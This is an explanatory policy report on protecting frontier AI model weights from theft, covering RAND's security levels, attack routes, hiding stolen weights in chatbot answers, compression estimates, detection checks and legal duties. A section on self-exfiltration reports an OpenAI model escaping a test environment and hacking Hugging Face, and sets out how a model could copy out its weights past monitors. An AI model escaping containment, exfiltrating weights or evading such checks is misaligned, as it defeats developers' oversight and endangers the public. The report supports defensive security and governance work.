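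The hardware needed to run a stolen model is affordable. A trillion weights stored at one byte each, a common format for running models, take up one terabyte. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 chips could hold the file, and two standard servers of eight chips each would leave some room. At the 2024 price of $30,000 a chip, those 16 chips would cost about $480,000, compared with $900 million for the 30,000 chips in the earlier example of a training run. A thief could also rent the chips.

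A thief can also train out the model's refusals cheaply. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, a 2026 paper on access to frontier AI, summarises the experiments on this. One team spent less than $200 on computing to undo the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a Meta chatbot with 70 billion weights. Another needed only about 100 training examples. Those models date from 2023, and later ones may resist better. However, a thief can keep trying, and the developer cannot correct the stolen copy.

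A developer's training methods are also worth stealing, but they are much harder to protect than the model's weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* explains that these methods are spread across code, documents, experiments and people's memories, and that an employee could reveal some of them in a short conversation. Weights are too large to memorise, and most people who work with a model never need to read the file, so a developer can keep the weights in a few places and guard those.

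### Five kinds of attacker

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including security staff from AI companies and government specialists, and sorted attackers into five groups by their resources and skill. Each security level describes the protection that should stop the matching group. Each level also includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
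| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, access records, standard commercial security products |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, managed encryption keys, a record of every copy, outside security tests |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Restricted software for using the weights, approval by more than one person, a programme against insider threats |
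| SL4 | Routine operations by leading intelligence services | Isolated storage, limits on outgoing data built into hardware, confidential computing |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Complete network isolation outside public service, protection equal to that for top-secret material, very few trusted suppliers |

At SL2, insiders are one of the biggest remaining risks, because that level assumes the attacker comes from outside. SL4 and SL5 differ mostly in how much effort the attacker is expected to make. Each of the leading intelligence services can mount more than 100 operations a year of the kind that SL4 should stop, but can give only a handful the top priority that SL5 is meant to withstand.

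RAND also asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. States hold stocks of software flaws that nobody else has found, so a developer has to expect some layers to fail. If an attacker had an even chance of getting through each layer, one attempt in four would defeat two layers, one in 16 would defeat four and one in 256 would defeat eight. As with safeguards against misuse, this works only if the layers do not share a flaw.

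The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2. They disagreed deeply about the top of the scale: some thought the SL3 measures would stop everybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the best-resourced states. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. Specialists have since drafted an *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, the first attempt to turn SL5 into detailed requirements for AI data centres.

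Because the levels depend on what attackers can do, a developer can fall behind without changing anything. Nevo, who led RAND's study, warns in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that AI models will increasingly strengthen attackers with few resources of their own. If a criminal group can use a model to find unknown software flaws, it gains one of the advantages that only intelligence services used to have. Nevo proposes a national programme to reach SL5.

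### Ways in

RAND lists 38 routes to the weights and found that attackers had already used the vast majority of them against real targets of some kind. They include:

- **Insiders.** An employee may sell access, give in to blackmail or have taken the job in order to steal.
- **Software and passwords.** Attackers exploit flaws in programs, or trick staff into giving up their login details.
- **Suppliers.** A developer depends on other companies' code, equipment and cloud services, and a weakness in any of these can let an attacker in.
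- **Physical access.** Someone may enter a data centre, tamper with a machine or pick up signals that it gives off.

A developer has to guard against every way of stealing a model, because a second, less secure copy of the weights makes the protections around the main copy useless. Attackers do not always need advanced methods. RAND cites the breach of LastPass, a company that stores passwords, which began with a flaw in media software on an employee's home computer. The software's maker had fixed the flaw more than two years earlier, but the employee had not installed the update.

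RAND judged that only states could realistically use eight of the 38 routes. Experts agreed fairly well on what weaker attackers could do but much less on what states could do, partly because the evidence on states is secret. They agreed that insiders were a significant danger, whatever the route.

### Fewer people and isolated machines

The simplest defence is to reduce the number of people who can read the weights. If 1,000 employees have access and each has a one in 10,000 chance of stealing them in a given year, the chance of at least one theft that year is nearly 10%. With 30 employees, it is 0.3%. Some of RAND's experts insisted that the weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens. Others thought such a deep cut unnecessary or impractical, since researchers work with the models every day.

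Restricted software eases this conflict by letting researchers send the model questions or start fine-tuning jobs without giving them access to the file. The developer then has to make sure this software has no flaws, which is easier if it is small and does only a few things. For riskier actions, the developer can require a second employee's approval, so a thief would need an accomplice.

Vetting reduces the chance that any one employee will steal a model. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), an agenda based on the views of more than 20 experts, calls for personnel checks adapted to people with access to sensitive AI capabilities. A private company can check a candidate's references and criminal record, but it cannot see what an intelligence service knows about the candidate's contacts. Even an employee who passed a thorough check can later run into debt or face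 threats against relatives abroad.

A developer can also disconnect the machines that store the weights from every outside network. An attacker on the internet would then need an insider or an infected device to reach them. For SL5, RAND recommends this isolation for all weights except those in production use. That is a large exception, because a model that answers the public must be connected to an outside network. Isolation also slows the developer's own work. For example, engineers may not be able to plug in an ordinary laptop to repair a fault, even one that has stopped an important job.

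### Encrypting weights in use

Developers can encrypt weights stored on a disk or crossing a network, and a thief who copies the encrypted file cannot use it without the key. But a chip has to decrypt the weights before it can calculate with them. **Confidential computing** protects the weights while they are decrypted. The hardware sets aside a closed area and receives the key only after checking that all the software running there is approved. Even the building's owner or a server administrator should be unable to look inside.

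RAND's experts overwhelmingly favoured it as the next step, although in mid-2024 it was not ready for large-scale use. In July 2026, Gekker and colleagues' experts ranked it fourth in importance among their priorities.

The protection has gaps. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026), in *CloakLM*, point out that current systems encrypt data moving between chips but leave the weights unencrypted in the chip's memory, protected only by access rules. Someone who can probe the hardware may still be able to read the weights. Every machine that handles the model must also support the protection, so a single older machine defeats it. Jain and colleagues say that the protection adds a delay of roughly 10 to 20%, and that most models in public service run without it.

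Developers often serve their models from rented machines in other companies' data centres, where the same weights sit in memory for weeks. Jain and colleagues propose scrambling the weights' arrangement in memory so that a raw copy makes no sense. They claim only that this makes theft harder, and it fails if the attacker has taken over the server's operating system.

A more ambitious idea is a sealed hardware module that runs a model but has no way to release its weights, much as a bank card can approve a payment without revealing its secret key. RAND recommended developing such devices in 2024, but on the 2026 list a tamper-proof module was still only a priority for future work.

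### Limits on data leaving the building

All these defences are meant to keep the thief away from the weights. If they fail, a limit on outgoing data can still slow the theft, because the file is so large. If a trillion weights take up one terabyte and only one gigabyte a day can leave, the theft takes 1,000 days. By then the model would be nearly three years old and probably worth little, and the developer would have had all that time to notice the theft.

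A thief can shorten this by compressing the file first. Tenfold compression cuts the time to 100 days.

A developer can enforce such a low limit on outgoing data from a room where it stores weights, but not from a popular chatbot. If a hundred million users each receive ten pages of text a day, about three terabytes leave the building daily. The thief then has to hide the stolen data in the chatbot's answers. One way is to take control of a server and make it choose between equally natural words according to a secret code. An accomplice with an ordinary account can then turn the text back into data.

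Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, estimate how long such a theft would take:

T = (M × c) / (E × N × s)

T is the time in days, M the size of the model, c the fraction left after compression, E the data sent to each user per day, N the number of accounts the thief controls and s the share of each answer that can hold hidden data. The calculation assumes a model with 1.8 trillion weights at two bytes each, or 3.6 terabytes. It also assumes that the thief has up to 200,000 fake accounts and can hide data in a tenth of the output. If the service sends only text, at 30 kilobytes per user per day, the thief gets 0.6 gigabytes a day, which is close to the limit in the example above.

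The table applies their formula and assumptions to four kinds of service.

| What each user receives in a day | Time without compression | Time with 32-fold compression |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| Text and one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| Text, an image and 30 minutes of voice | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |
| All of these and 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

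Brown and colleagues also assume that the developer has a 0.1% chance of detecting the thief each day. For the text service, compression would raise the thief's chance of finishing undetected from about 0.25% to 83%. The detection rate is the weakest part of the estimate because they hold it constant, although a thief who ran 200,000 accounts at full speed would surely attract more attention than one who ran 200.

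An inexpensive precaution that also follows from the table is to keep the language model on servers that send out only text, and to produce images, voice and video on other machines. The large flow of image, voice and video data to users then never passes through the servers that hold the language model's weights. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about output limits in general. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal service, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate use.

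### What the compression study measured

Engineers compress models to make them cheaper to run, usually to a half or a quarter of their size. They stop there because they need the compressed model to work immediately. A thief can compress the model further and repair the damage later with some extra training.

Brown and colleagues tested this on Qwen2-1.5B, a small Chinese model with 1.5 billion weights of 16 bits each. They split the weights into short groups, replaced each group with the nearest entry in a shared list of patterns, and repeated the process on the remaining errors. Then they repaired the model by training it on a billion tokens, about 0.01% of the text its makers had used. They measured the result on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, on which random guessing scores about 25%.

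| Bits per weight | Approximate compression | MMLU score, 1.5-billion-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | None | 56.5% |
| 2.03 | 8-fold | 55.5% |
| 1.15 | 14-fold | 54.9% |
| 0.58 | 28-fold | 48.4% |

A leading existing compression method scored no better than guessing at the two smallest sizes. To check whether the repair training had simply retaught the answers, Brown and colleagues gave the same training to a model with random weights, which also scored at chance.

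These results show that a thief could shrink a small model about fourteenfold with little loss of performance. The evidence for larger models is weaker than the paper's headline range of 16-fold to 100-fold suggests. The score of a model with seven billion weights fell from 70.5% to 61.2% at about sevenfold compression and to 48.5% at about tenfold, although it had only a twentieth as much repair training. For Llama-3-70B, Brown and colleagues found that the compressed weights still matched the originals well at 160-fold, but they did not test what the compressed model could do. Nobody has published a test of this kind on a frontier model, and if a developer already stores its weights in one byte each, a thief could compress them only half as much. Tenfold is still a sensible assumption for a security plan, since underestimating how far a thief could compress the model would do much more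 harm than overestimating it.

### Countermeasures

Brown and colleagues tried three ways of changing the weights themselves. They retrained a model to leave fewer patterns in its weights for compression to exploit, but this made it only 3 to 10% harder to compress, so a theft that would have taken 100 days would take at most 110.

They also examined a "moving target" defence, in which the developer keeps rearranging the weights without changing the model's answers, so that pieces stolen on different days should no longer fit together. But an attacker can convert the pieces back to a standard form. Brown and colleagues did this for one layer of a model and made it work again after a few dozen steps of training. Restoring a whole model proved much harder, so the defence may have some value.

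They had more success with a hidden mark that records where and when a copy was made. Adding it to one layer took a tenth of a second, and they could still read it perfectly after further training on 1.2 million tokens. They did not test it against a thief who tried to erase it. A developer who found a stolen copy could use the mark to learn which data centre it came from and fix the security weakness there, but the mark would not prevent the theft itself.

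Another approach is to check the model's answers for hidden data. A model chooses each word partly at random, using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. If a second, trusted machine has the same model, question and seed, it should choose almost exactly the same words. A hijacked server has to change some of those words to hide data in them. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, built such a check and tested it on models with 3 to 30 billion weights. Chips round their calculations slightly differently, so the check has to tolerate a few mismatches, and a careful thief can hide data in them. In the best case, this left less than 0.5% of the traffic for hidden data. At that rate, stealing a one-terabyte model from a server that sends 1,000 gigabytes a day would take more than 200 days instead of one.

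Compression would reduce that gain too. If the thief compressed the file tenfold, 200 days would become 20. That would still give a security team time to respond, which is the main purpose of the check. Rinberg and colleagues contrast this with a theft in which 10,000 hijacked servers each send out a ten-thousandth of the weights before anyone can react.

*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) describes a version that can test every answer as it appears without building up false alarms. It still missed some attackers who knew the seed and hid only a few hundredths of a bit in each token. At three hundredths of a bit per token, leaking a terabyte of weights would take about 270 trillion tokens, so the weights are fairly safe. But leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take fewer than 9,000 tokens, or a few long answers, and a thief might use that key to decrypt a copy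 of the weights stored elsewhere.

No combination of these measures is certain to stop a determined state. This may be why the experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues rated a national strategy for deterring states from stealing or sabotaging AI systems as most important. Some of the paper's authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security tests to AI developers. They disclose that Irregular could profit from several of the recommendations, though deterrence is not one of its services.

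### Distillation through ordinary accounts

A company that wants to distil a rival's model can collect its answers through ordinary accounts, without breaking into anything. The company needs a good model of its own to start from and chips to train it, and the result is usually weaker than the original. Brown and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers recovered the exact final layer of a model through ordinary queries, but nobody has publicly shown how to obtain a whole frontier model this way.

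In January 2025 OpenAI said it had seen evidence that DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had used the outputs of OpenAI's models for training. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. These accusations rest largely on the American companies' own records, which outsiders cannot check.

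At 1,000 tokens per answer, 16 million answers would total 16 billion tokens, about a thousandth of the text in the earlier example of a frontier training run. That much text could teach a model particular skills, such as programming or step-by-step reasoning, but could not replace the main stage of training.

The measures that protect weights do almost nothing against distillation, which uses the answers the developer sells. Developers can verify customers' identities, limit the number of questions per account, look for groups of accounts that behave alike, and show a summary of a model's reasoning instead of the full text. In the Anthropic case, the accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could easily exceed. A limit low enough to stop the copying would also have blocked many paying customers.

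Distillation usually breaks the developer's terms of service, but the law is less clear on whether it is theft. Distillation also matters for weaponisation, because the new model has only the safeguards that its maker adds.

### Known incidents

People with permission to use the weights caused the best-known leaks. In early 2023 Meta gave its first Llama model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted the file online. In January 2024 the head of the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of a customer had leaked a compressed version of one of its models. Neither company could withdraw the leaked copies. RAND counts one of these leaks, and arguably both, as involving a model that was among the most capable of its time.

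The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025. A breach at Fireworks AI, a Californian company that trains and runs models for more than 10,000 customers, has since come close to such a theft. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that the company discovered on 6 October 2026 that a criminal group had broken in. On 24 October an intruder reached the company's development machines through a cloud provider that had been hacked the day before.

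Fireworks at first saw no sign that the intruders had reached models. In November it acknowledged that they had accessed incomplete model weights belonging to a small number of customers (杨, 2026, *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*). The group apparently wanted login tokens, which criminals resell to people who then use AI services at the victim's expense, so it may not have been seeking the weights. Nothing suggests that it obtained a complete frontier model. But it got in through a supplier's supplier, a route RAND had described, and Fireworks holds other developers' weights.

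The short list of incidents is only weak evidence that weights are safe. Skilled intruders often stay in a network undetected for years, and many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the state attacks they knew of had never become public. A state that stole a model would have strong reason to run it in secret. The victim might never learn of the theft or prefer not to announce it.

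### A model that copies itself out

In 2024, MIRI warned the senators that a model might copy its own weights out of the company, which was then a largely theoretical concern. But in July 2026, OpenAI's systems broke out of a testing environment and hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face, according to *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (O'Brien, 2026). OpenAI's later technical report, summarised in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026), showed that the company had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments.

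To copy itself, a model would have to do more than leave a test environment. A running model does not normally have access to its own weights, so it would have to break into the machines that store them, send about a terabyte of data out of the building without setting off an alarm, and find a dozen or more suitable chips to run the copy. The defences against human thieves apply at each of these steps.

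The models are nonetheless in a better position than most human thieves. Developers use them to write code and run experiments, so the models already work inside the network, often with valid passwords, and thousands of copies can work at once. In RAND's terms, they combine an insider's access with some of a professional hacker's skills. Gekker and colleagues' experts ranked studying AI systems that attack their own hosts fifth among the most cost-effective priorities.

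Some defences would need to change. Rinberg and colleagues note that their check does not protect against a model that reveals its weights as part of its intended behaviour, because the trusted machine would produce the same answer. Vetting has no direct equivalent for models, since a model may behave differently in a test than at work. Restricting access is more promising. A developer can withhold passwords to the stored weights from its models, require a person's approval for large transfers, and apply the limit on outgoing data to its research machines as well as to the public service.

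## How much security would the law demand, and do developers provide it?

No American law in force specifies how strong a developer's security must be. California lets each large developer write its own rules. The FRONTIER Act would add a federal minimum, but nobody has drafted that minimum yet. The EU requires "adequate" protection. Developers' published commitments range from three pages of technical detail to a single phrase, and by late 2025 no developer had shown that its measures were strong enough to meet its own goals.

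### Three ways to write the duty

The first way is to have a government agency set the standard. The lapsed bill of December 2024, whose text is in AGORA, would have had the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) "develop or identify cybersecurity standards". Developers would have had to implement them to protect "model weights and other sensitive information", or pay up to $1 million a day. The words "other sensitive information" would have let CISA protect training methods as well, which a rule about weights alone leaves out.

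The drafting had gaps. The bill set a one-year deadline for its red-teaming standards but none for CISA's standards. The government could ban a model's release only for insufficiently mitigated weapons or cyber risks, so careless security would probably have led only to a fine. The bill defined a covered model as one "accessible to users in the United States", so a developer could have argued that the security duty did not apply until release. However, the bill elsewhere counted anyone who takes steps to start a training run as a developer.

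The second way is to make developers publish their own rules and follow them. The FRONTIER Act, the U.S. House bill, requires a large developer's framework to cover "Cybersecurity to secure nonpublic model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer". The word "modification" extends the requirement from theft to sabotage as well. The developer may black out details that would help an attacker, but the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security gets the full text.

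The Under Secretary would also have to issue minimum requirements for frameworks, including their security provisions, within 180 days of the Act's passage. The bill does not specify how strict these requirements should be. They could require only that a developer name a responsible manager, or they could require security close to SL3 on RAND's scale, which should stop criminal groups and disgruntled employees. A developer may weaken its own framework as long as it publishes a justification within 30 days, so only the federal minimum would limit how weak the framework could become.

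California's law requires a similar description from large developers but sets no minimum standard. A developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. However, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) points out that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation. The approach also rewards vagueness, because a company that commits to little is unlikely to breach its framework.

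The EU AI Act takes the third way, a general duty that officials interpret. Developers of models with systemic risk must ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act's Code of Practice, which companies may sign to show that they comply, is more specific. Signatories must name the attackers they intend to stop, including at least insiders and outside groups without state backing, and adopt measures to stop them. The Code's list of measures includes a register of every device that holds the weights, encryption, background checks and independent security reviews. It also covers models that try to copy themselves to outside systems.

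*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) finds that the Act itself contains relatively little on malicious misuse, while the Code requires extensive cybersecurity measures. But the Code is voluntary, and it exempts any model less capable than one the public can already download. As open-weight models improve, that exemption will cover more closed models.

A company might promise only "appropriate" security in its framework while letting 500 employees copy the weights without a colleague's approval.

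| Instrument | Who sets the level of protection | Could a regulator fault the company? |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 bill | CISA | Yes, if CISA's standard requires a second approval |
| California SB 53 | The developer | Perhaps for a vague framework, but hardly for the weak control |
| FRONTIER Act | The developer, above a federal minimum | Only if the minimum covers access to weights |
| EU AI Act | The developer at first, then the Commission | Yes, if the Commission finds the protection inadequate |

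The European wording applies most broadly, because a regulator can object to security weaknesses that no one foresaw when writing the rules. It also gives developers the least certainty, since a company could follow the Code carefully and still disagree with officials about which attackers it ought to withstand.

### What developers promise

Twelve companies published frontier AI frameworks after a summit in Seoul in 2024. Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored them on 65 criteria that draw on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the highest score on every criterion would have scored 54%.

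Scores for security measures varied more than those for any other kind of safeguard:

| Company | Score | What the framework offers |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 74% | Nearly three pages, including named encryption standards |
| Microsoft | 49% | Specific measures for high-risk models |
| Anthropic | 40% | Detail for its lower level of protection, only broad outcomes for the next |
| OpenAI | 40% | Detail for models of "High" capability, none for "Critical" |
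| Meta | 10% | A minimal reference |
| xAI | 0% | A phrase about "appropriate information security standards" |
| Naver | 0% | No measures |

A useful security commitment names the attackers the company means to stop and describes measures that could stop them. Few frameworks do both. Meta scored 75% for stating its security goals but only 10% for its measures, while OpenAI scored 10% for goals and 40% for measures. Google DeepMind did well on goals because it tied specific model abilities to RAND's security levels, which gives outsiders something definite to check.

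G42, a company based in Abu Dhabi, received the highest score for goals, 90%. In its framework, G42 aims to make it "highly unlikely" that even a state-sponsored group could obtain the weights of its more dangerous models. RAND's experts doubted that anyone could yet guarantee this against the most capable states. The score is high because Stelling and colleagues assessed whether a commitment was present, and they acknowledge that they could not assess whether it was realistic. They also disclose that SaferAI helped G42 write the framework.

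A company with a low score may still have good security, because developers have a good reason to keep some defences secret and may do more than they publish. A company may also do less than it publishes, as when xAI released Grok 4 without the report on test results that its framework had promised. Independent evidence could settle such doubts, but there was little of it. Amazon scored 50% for showing that its measures met its goals, partly because it checks some of those measures with mathematical proofs, but eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less.

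The frameworks of OpenAI and Anthropic also contained an escape clause. If a competitor had released an equally dangerous model without equivalent safeguards, the company could relax its own, since the added risk would be small. There is some sense in this, because guarding a model achieves less when thieves can get an equivalent elsewhere. But if every company reasons this way, the least careful one sets the level for all. (The assessment covers Anthropic's policy of May 2025, which the company replaced in February 2026.)

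### Anthropic's delay

In November 2026 Anthropic judged its security too weak for its next model. It delayed the start of pre-training by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the protection of its weights and the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches what people intend). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that the company would now require "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time".

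Amodei said Anthropic had not suffered a breach. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from frontier work to other tasks, including alignment.

The decision is good evidence that a leading developer will accept a significant delay for security even when the law does not require it. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead would lose about half of it through a six-week delay.

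It also shows how much depends on a company's own judgement. The passage names no security level or attacker, so outsiders cannot tell what Anthropic lacked in November or whether that will be in place in January. Six weeks is enough time to cut the number of people with access or tighten the limits on outgoing data, but not to build an isolated data centre.

Amodei does not want to leave this to companies and proposes "blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds" unless safety and security improve to match (Ortutay 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). No American bill that sets security duties would yet impose such a block before training.

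### What happened in other industries

Other industries already have compulsory security rules. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) looked at how those rules had worked. They say they compared seven American regimes, though their table lists eight. These cover nuclear plants, chemical sites, the electricity grid, health records, payment cards, defence contractors and cloud services for government. They also interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity.

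The regimes mostly arose because companies had too little reason to protect other people. In a hypothetical case, a theft would cost the developer $1 billion and everyone else $20 billion, and a security upgrade would cut the yearly chance of theft from 5% to 1%. The upgrade would be worth $40 million a year to the developer and $840 million to society as a whole, so a developer that considers only its own losses would refuse to pay $100 million a year for it.

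Chemical plants have the same problem, since more than 89 million Americans live or work within two miles of a high-risk site. The government set 18 security goals, such as deterring theft and controlling access, and each plant chose its own way to meet them and submitted a plan for approval. This flexibility is useful because a fence may suit an isolated factory, while locks on one building would do more for a university laboratory in the middle of an open campus.

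However, flexible goals did not keep the rules up to date. Reviewers found that the government had not revised its cybersecurity guidance for chemical sites in more than a decade. The law behind the programme expired in 2023, and officials lost the power to enforce it.

Health care is an example of a field whose regulator is too small. The rules on patient records cover more than a million organisations, but between 2010 and 2023 the number of investigators fell by 30%, to just 60 at one point, while complaints and breaches rose. For years the government relied largely on organisations to assess themselves, and when it began to check, it found widespread failures. Small clinics struggled even to complete the required risk assessments because they had no security specialists.

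The nuclear regulator has much stronger leverage, because a plant cannot operate without a licence and the regulator can suspend that licence. The electricity industry first tried a voluntary system, which some companies did not fully follow. After the 2003 blackout, Congress made the standards compulsory, and the industry's own body continued to write them with federal approval.

Mitch and colleagues conclude that such a regime needs a capable overseer, clear requirements, independent checks and real consequences. They found security gaps more often where one of these was weak. They could not tell which regime produced the best security, because there is little public data on how well protected the regulated companies actually were. Their lessons are therefore more about complying with rules than about stopping attackers.

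AI would be easier to supervise in one respect, because an overseer would deal with perhaps a dozen frontier developers rather than a million clinics and could learn each company's systems in detail.

### RAND's options for AI

The study sets out four approaches but does not recommend one. It advises policymakers to choose based on how dangerous they think advanced AI is and how much they trust market incentives.

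| Approach | Who has to comply | Expected security | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal standards by law | Developers above compute thresholds | High | High |
| Conditions for selling to government | Developers that want federal customers | Medium | Medium |
| Certification by an industry body | Members who join | Medium to low | Low |
| Government help without standards | Nobody | Low | None |

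Under the first approach, a developer of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would write a plan for defending against states and submit it to a Commerce Department institute. The law would prescribe some controls but let developers choose how to meet the harder goals. One sample goal is to prevent sophisticated states from accessing, copying or tampering with the weights.

The detailed standards are less ambitious than that goal. According to the study's notes, they would generally correspond to SL3 and SL4, which do not cover defence against a leading state's top-priority operations. SL5 appears only in the second approach, for models that handle secret and top-secret government data. Oddly, the government would demand the strongest protection for a model that handles its secrets, but not necessarily for one that could help someone make a pathogen.

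The lowest tier, by contrast, demands too much. Developers of models below 10^23 operations would still have to register them and meet the baseline controls, which the study suggests setting at about SL3. Read literally, this would require a university group with a small language model to have defences against organised crime. The thresholds are only examples, and a sensible law would exempt such models or require much less of their developers.

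An agency that wanted to impose such security requirements would first have to write many of them. Mitch and colleagues compared the 126 measures that RAND recommends for SL2 to SL4 with five published sets of security standards. Several important measures had no explicit standard, including monitoring how software interacts with the weights, staging trial thefts and building four independent layers of defence. CISA could not have simply "identified" standards for these, as the 2024 bill allowed. The standards institute NIST has begun releasing early drafts of AI standards to save time, but a hasty standard could entrench a poor method before anyone has found a good one.

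### What companies cannot do alone

Some of the strongest defences do not yet exist at the necessary scale, so developers couldn't buy them ready-made even if the law required them. At the time of the RAND study, nobody had run confidential computing, which protects weights while they are in use, across an entire frontier training cluster, and the largest data centres may soon hold millions of chips. Sealed hardware modules for the weights still need prototypes.

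Developers also know less than governments about who is trying to steal their models. An intelligence service may learn that a foreign agency has recruited an engineer or found a flaw in a particular router. The developer could act on this information at once, but it is often classified. The government could give security clearances to some of the developer's staff, who would read the material in specially protected rooms and could not share it with most colleagues. Or it could send a short unclassified extract that describes the threat but hides the source.

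People whom Mitch and colleagues interviewed complained that government warnings were sometimes irrelevant or impossible to act on, and that too many agencies were involved. The study recommends making a single agency the main contact and giving AI companies higher priority in intelligence collection. It advises against simply sending more alerts, because a small security team that receives hundreds a day may overlook the one that matters.

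The government could also offer developers its expertise. The National Security Agency and CISA have teams that imitate foreign hackers, and they already test defence contractors free of charge. Federal programmes that vet transport workers, among others, could also vet employees with access to model weights.

### A fixed standard or a rising one

Supporters of a fixed high standard argue that a stolen model cannot be recovered, so protection has to be in place before anyone knows it is needed. They also argue that with a common rule, careful companies would no longer fear that a careless competitor will overtake them, and chip makers and builders would have a reason to start work now on products that take years to develop.

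The main objection to requiring SL5 is that no developer can meet it. If Congress required it next year, every frontier developer would have to stop training or break the law. The work might continue in countries without such a rule, which could leave the models less secure than before. A high standard also favours the richest firms. In the defence industry, many suppliers with fewer than 50 employees report that security rules keep them out of government work.

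A standard that rises with a model's danger avoids some of this. It requires little for harmless models and reserves the costly measures for the few that could do great damage. The EU's Code works roughly this way, because signatories must consider their models' current and expected abilities when deciding whom to defend against. Google DeepMind's framework and Amodei's proposal follow the same principle.

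If the duty to secure a model begins when a test finds a dangerous ability, and a secure facility takes three years to build, the company must either protect the model weakly for those years or go without it. The Code's reference to expected abilities helps only if companies forecast those abilities honestly and early. A test may also understate the danger, because a thief can train a stolen model further.

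Others propose that the government help developers without imposing a standard. This is the quickest and cheapest course, and it avoids slowing anyone down, but the companies most in need of help can decline it. Mitch and colleagues expect it to give the least security of their four approaches. The government could also combine help with a mandate. A strict duty would be much more reasonable if the government supplied the intelligence and testing that companies need to meet it.

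A workable law might set a minimum near SL3 for all frontier developers now and announce dates for SL4 and SL5, which could be postponed if the hardware is late. That would give suppliers and builders notice without outlawing training in the meantime. The most valuable models would still be exposed to theft by a determined state for some years, and the only complete protection during that time would be not to train them.

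### What it would cost

The RAND study rates the burden of its options as low, medium or high. A frontier developer's total costs are hard to estimate from outside, but the figures already given allow rough estimates of some parts. Confidential computing slows a model by about 10 to 20%. A company that serves its customers with 30,000 chips at $30,000 each would need 3,000 to 6,000 more to make up for this. These would cost $90 million to $180 million, a tenth to a fifth of what it spent on the original chips.

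Delay would hurt a company mainly by setting it back against competitors. If those 30,000 chips lose their $900 million value evenly over five years, leaving them idle for six weeks would waste about $21 million, but in practice the company would use them for something else.

Penalties need to be set with these sums in mind. At $1 million a day, the maximum in the 2024 bill, a company could ignore a $180 million security requirement for six months before the fines matched the expense. The FRONTIER Act has the same daily figure but applies it to each violation, and the Attorney General could also ask a court to order compliance. RAND's sample penalties for the worst failures start at $10 million and add $5 million a day, with a suggested cap of 2% of yearly revenue. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the fines would reach the $400 million cap after 78 days. They would then stop rising,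 though the regulator in RAND's scheme could also halt training or deployment.

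## How could anyone check that developers comply?

Each of the three duties has to be checked differently. A frontier training run occupies tens of thousands of chips for weeks or months, so officials can look for unreported runs without relying on the developer's word. Testers can judge safeguards against weaponisation by attacking the finished model. Evidence of weak security is mostly in access logs, server rooms and staff habits, which someone has to go inside the company to see. No American law yet in effect requires developers to admit outside assessors.

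### Finding a training run from outside

The senators' bill of December 2024, which is in AGORA, would have created two sources of information that do not depend on the developer. It would have required owners of very large data centres to report their facilities, and sellers of chips and cloud computing to identify their foreign customers.

The reporting line for a data centre was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations a second, which takes about 100,000 H100 chips. In practice a cluster manages perhaps 40% of its maximum, so the time it needs for a run of 10^26 operations is

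10^26 ÷ (0.4 × 10^20) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds

or about 29 days. A cluster half that size falls below the line and does the same work in about 58 days.

| Theoretical maximum, operations a second | Approximate number of H100s | Days to reach 10^26 at 40% use | Must the owner report it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^20 | 200,000 | 14 | Yes |
| 10^20 | 100,000 | 29 | Yes |
| 5 × 10^19 | 50,000 | 58 | No |
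| 1.6 × 10^19 | 16,000 | 181 | No |

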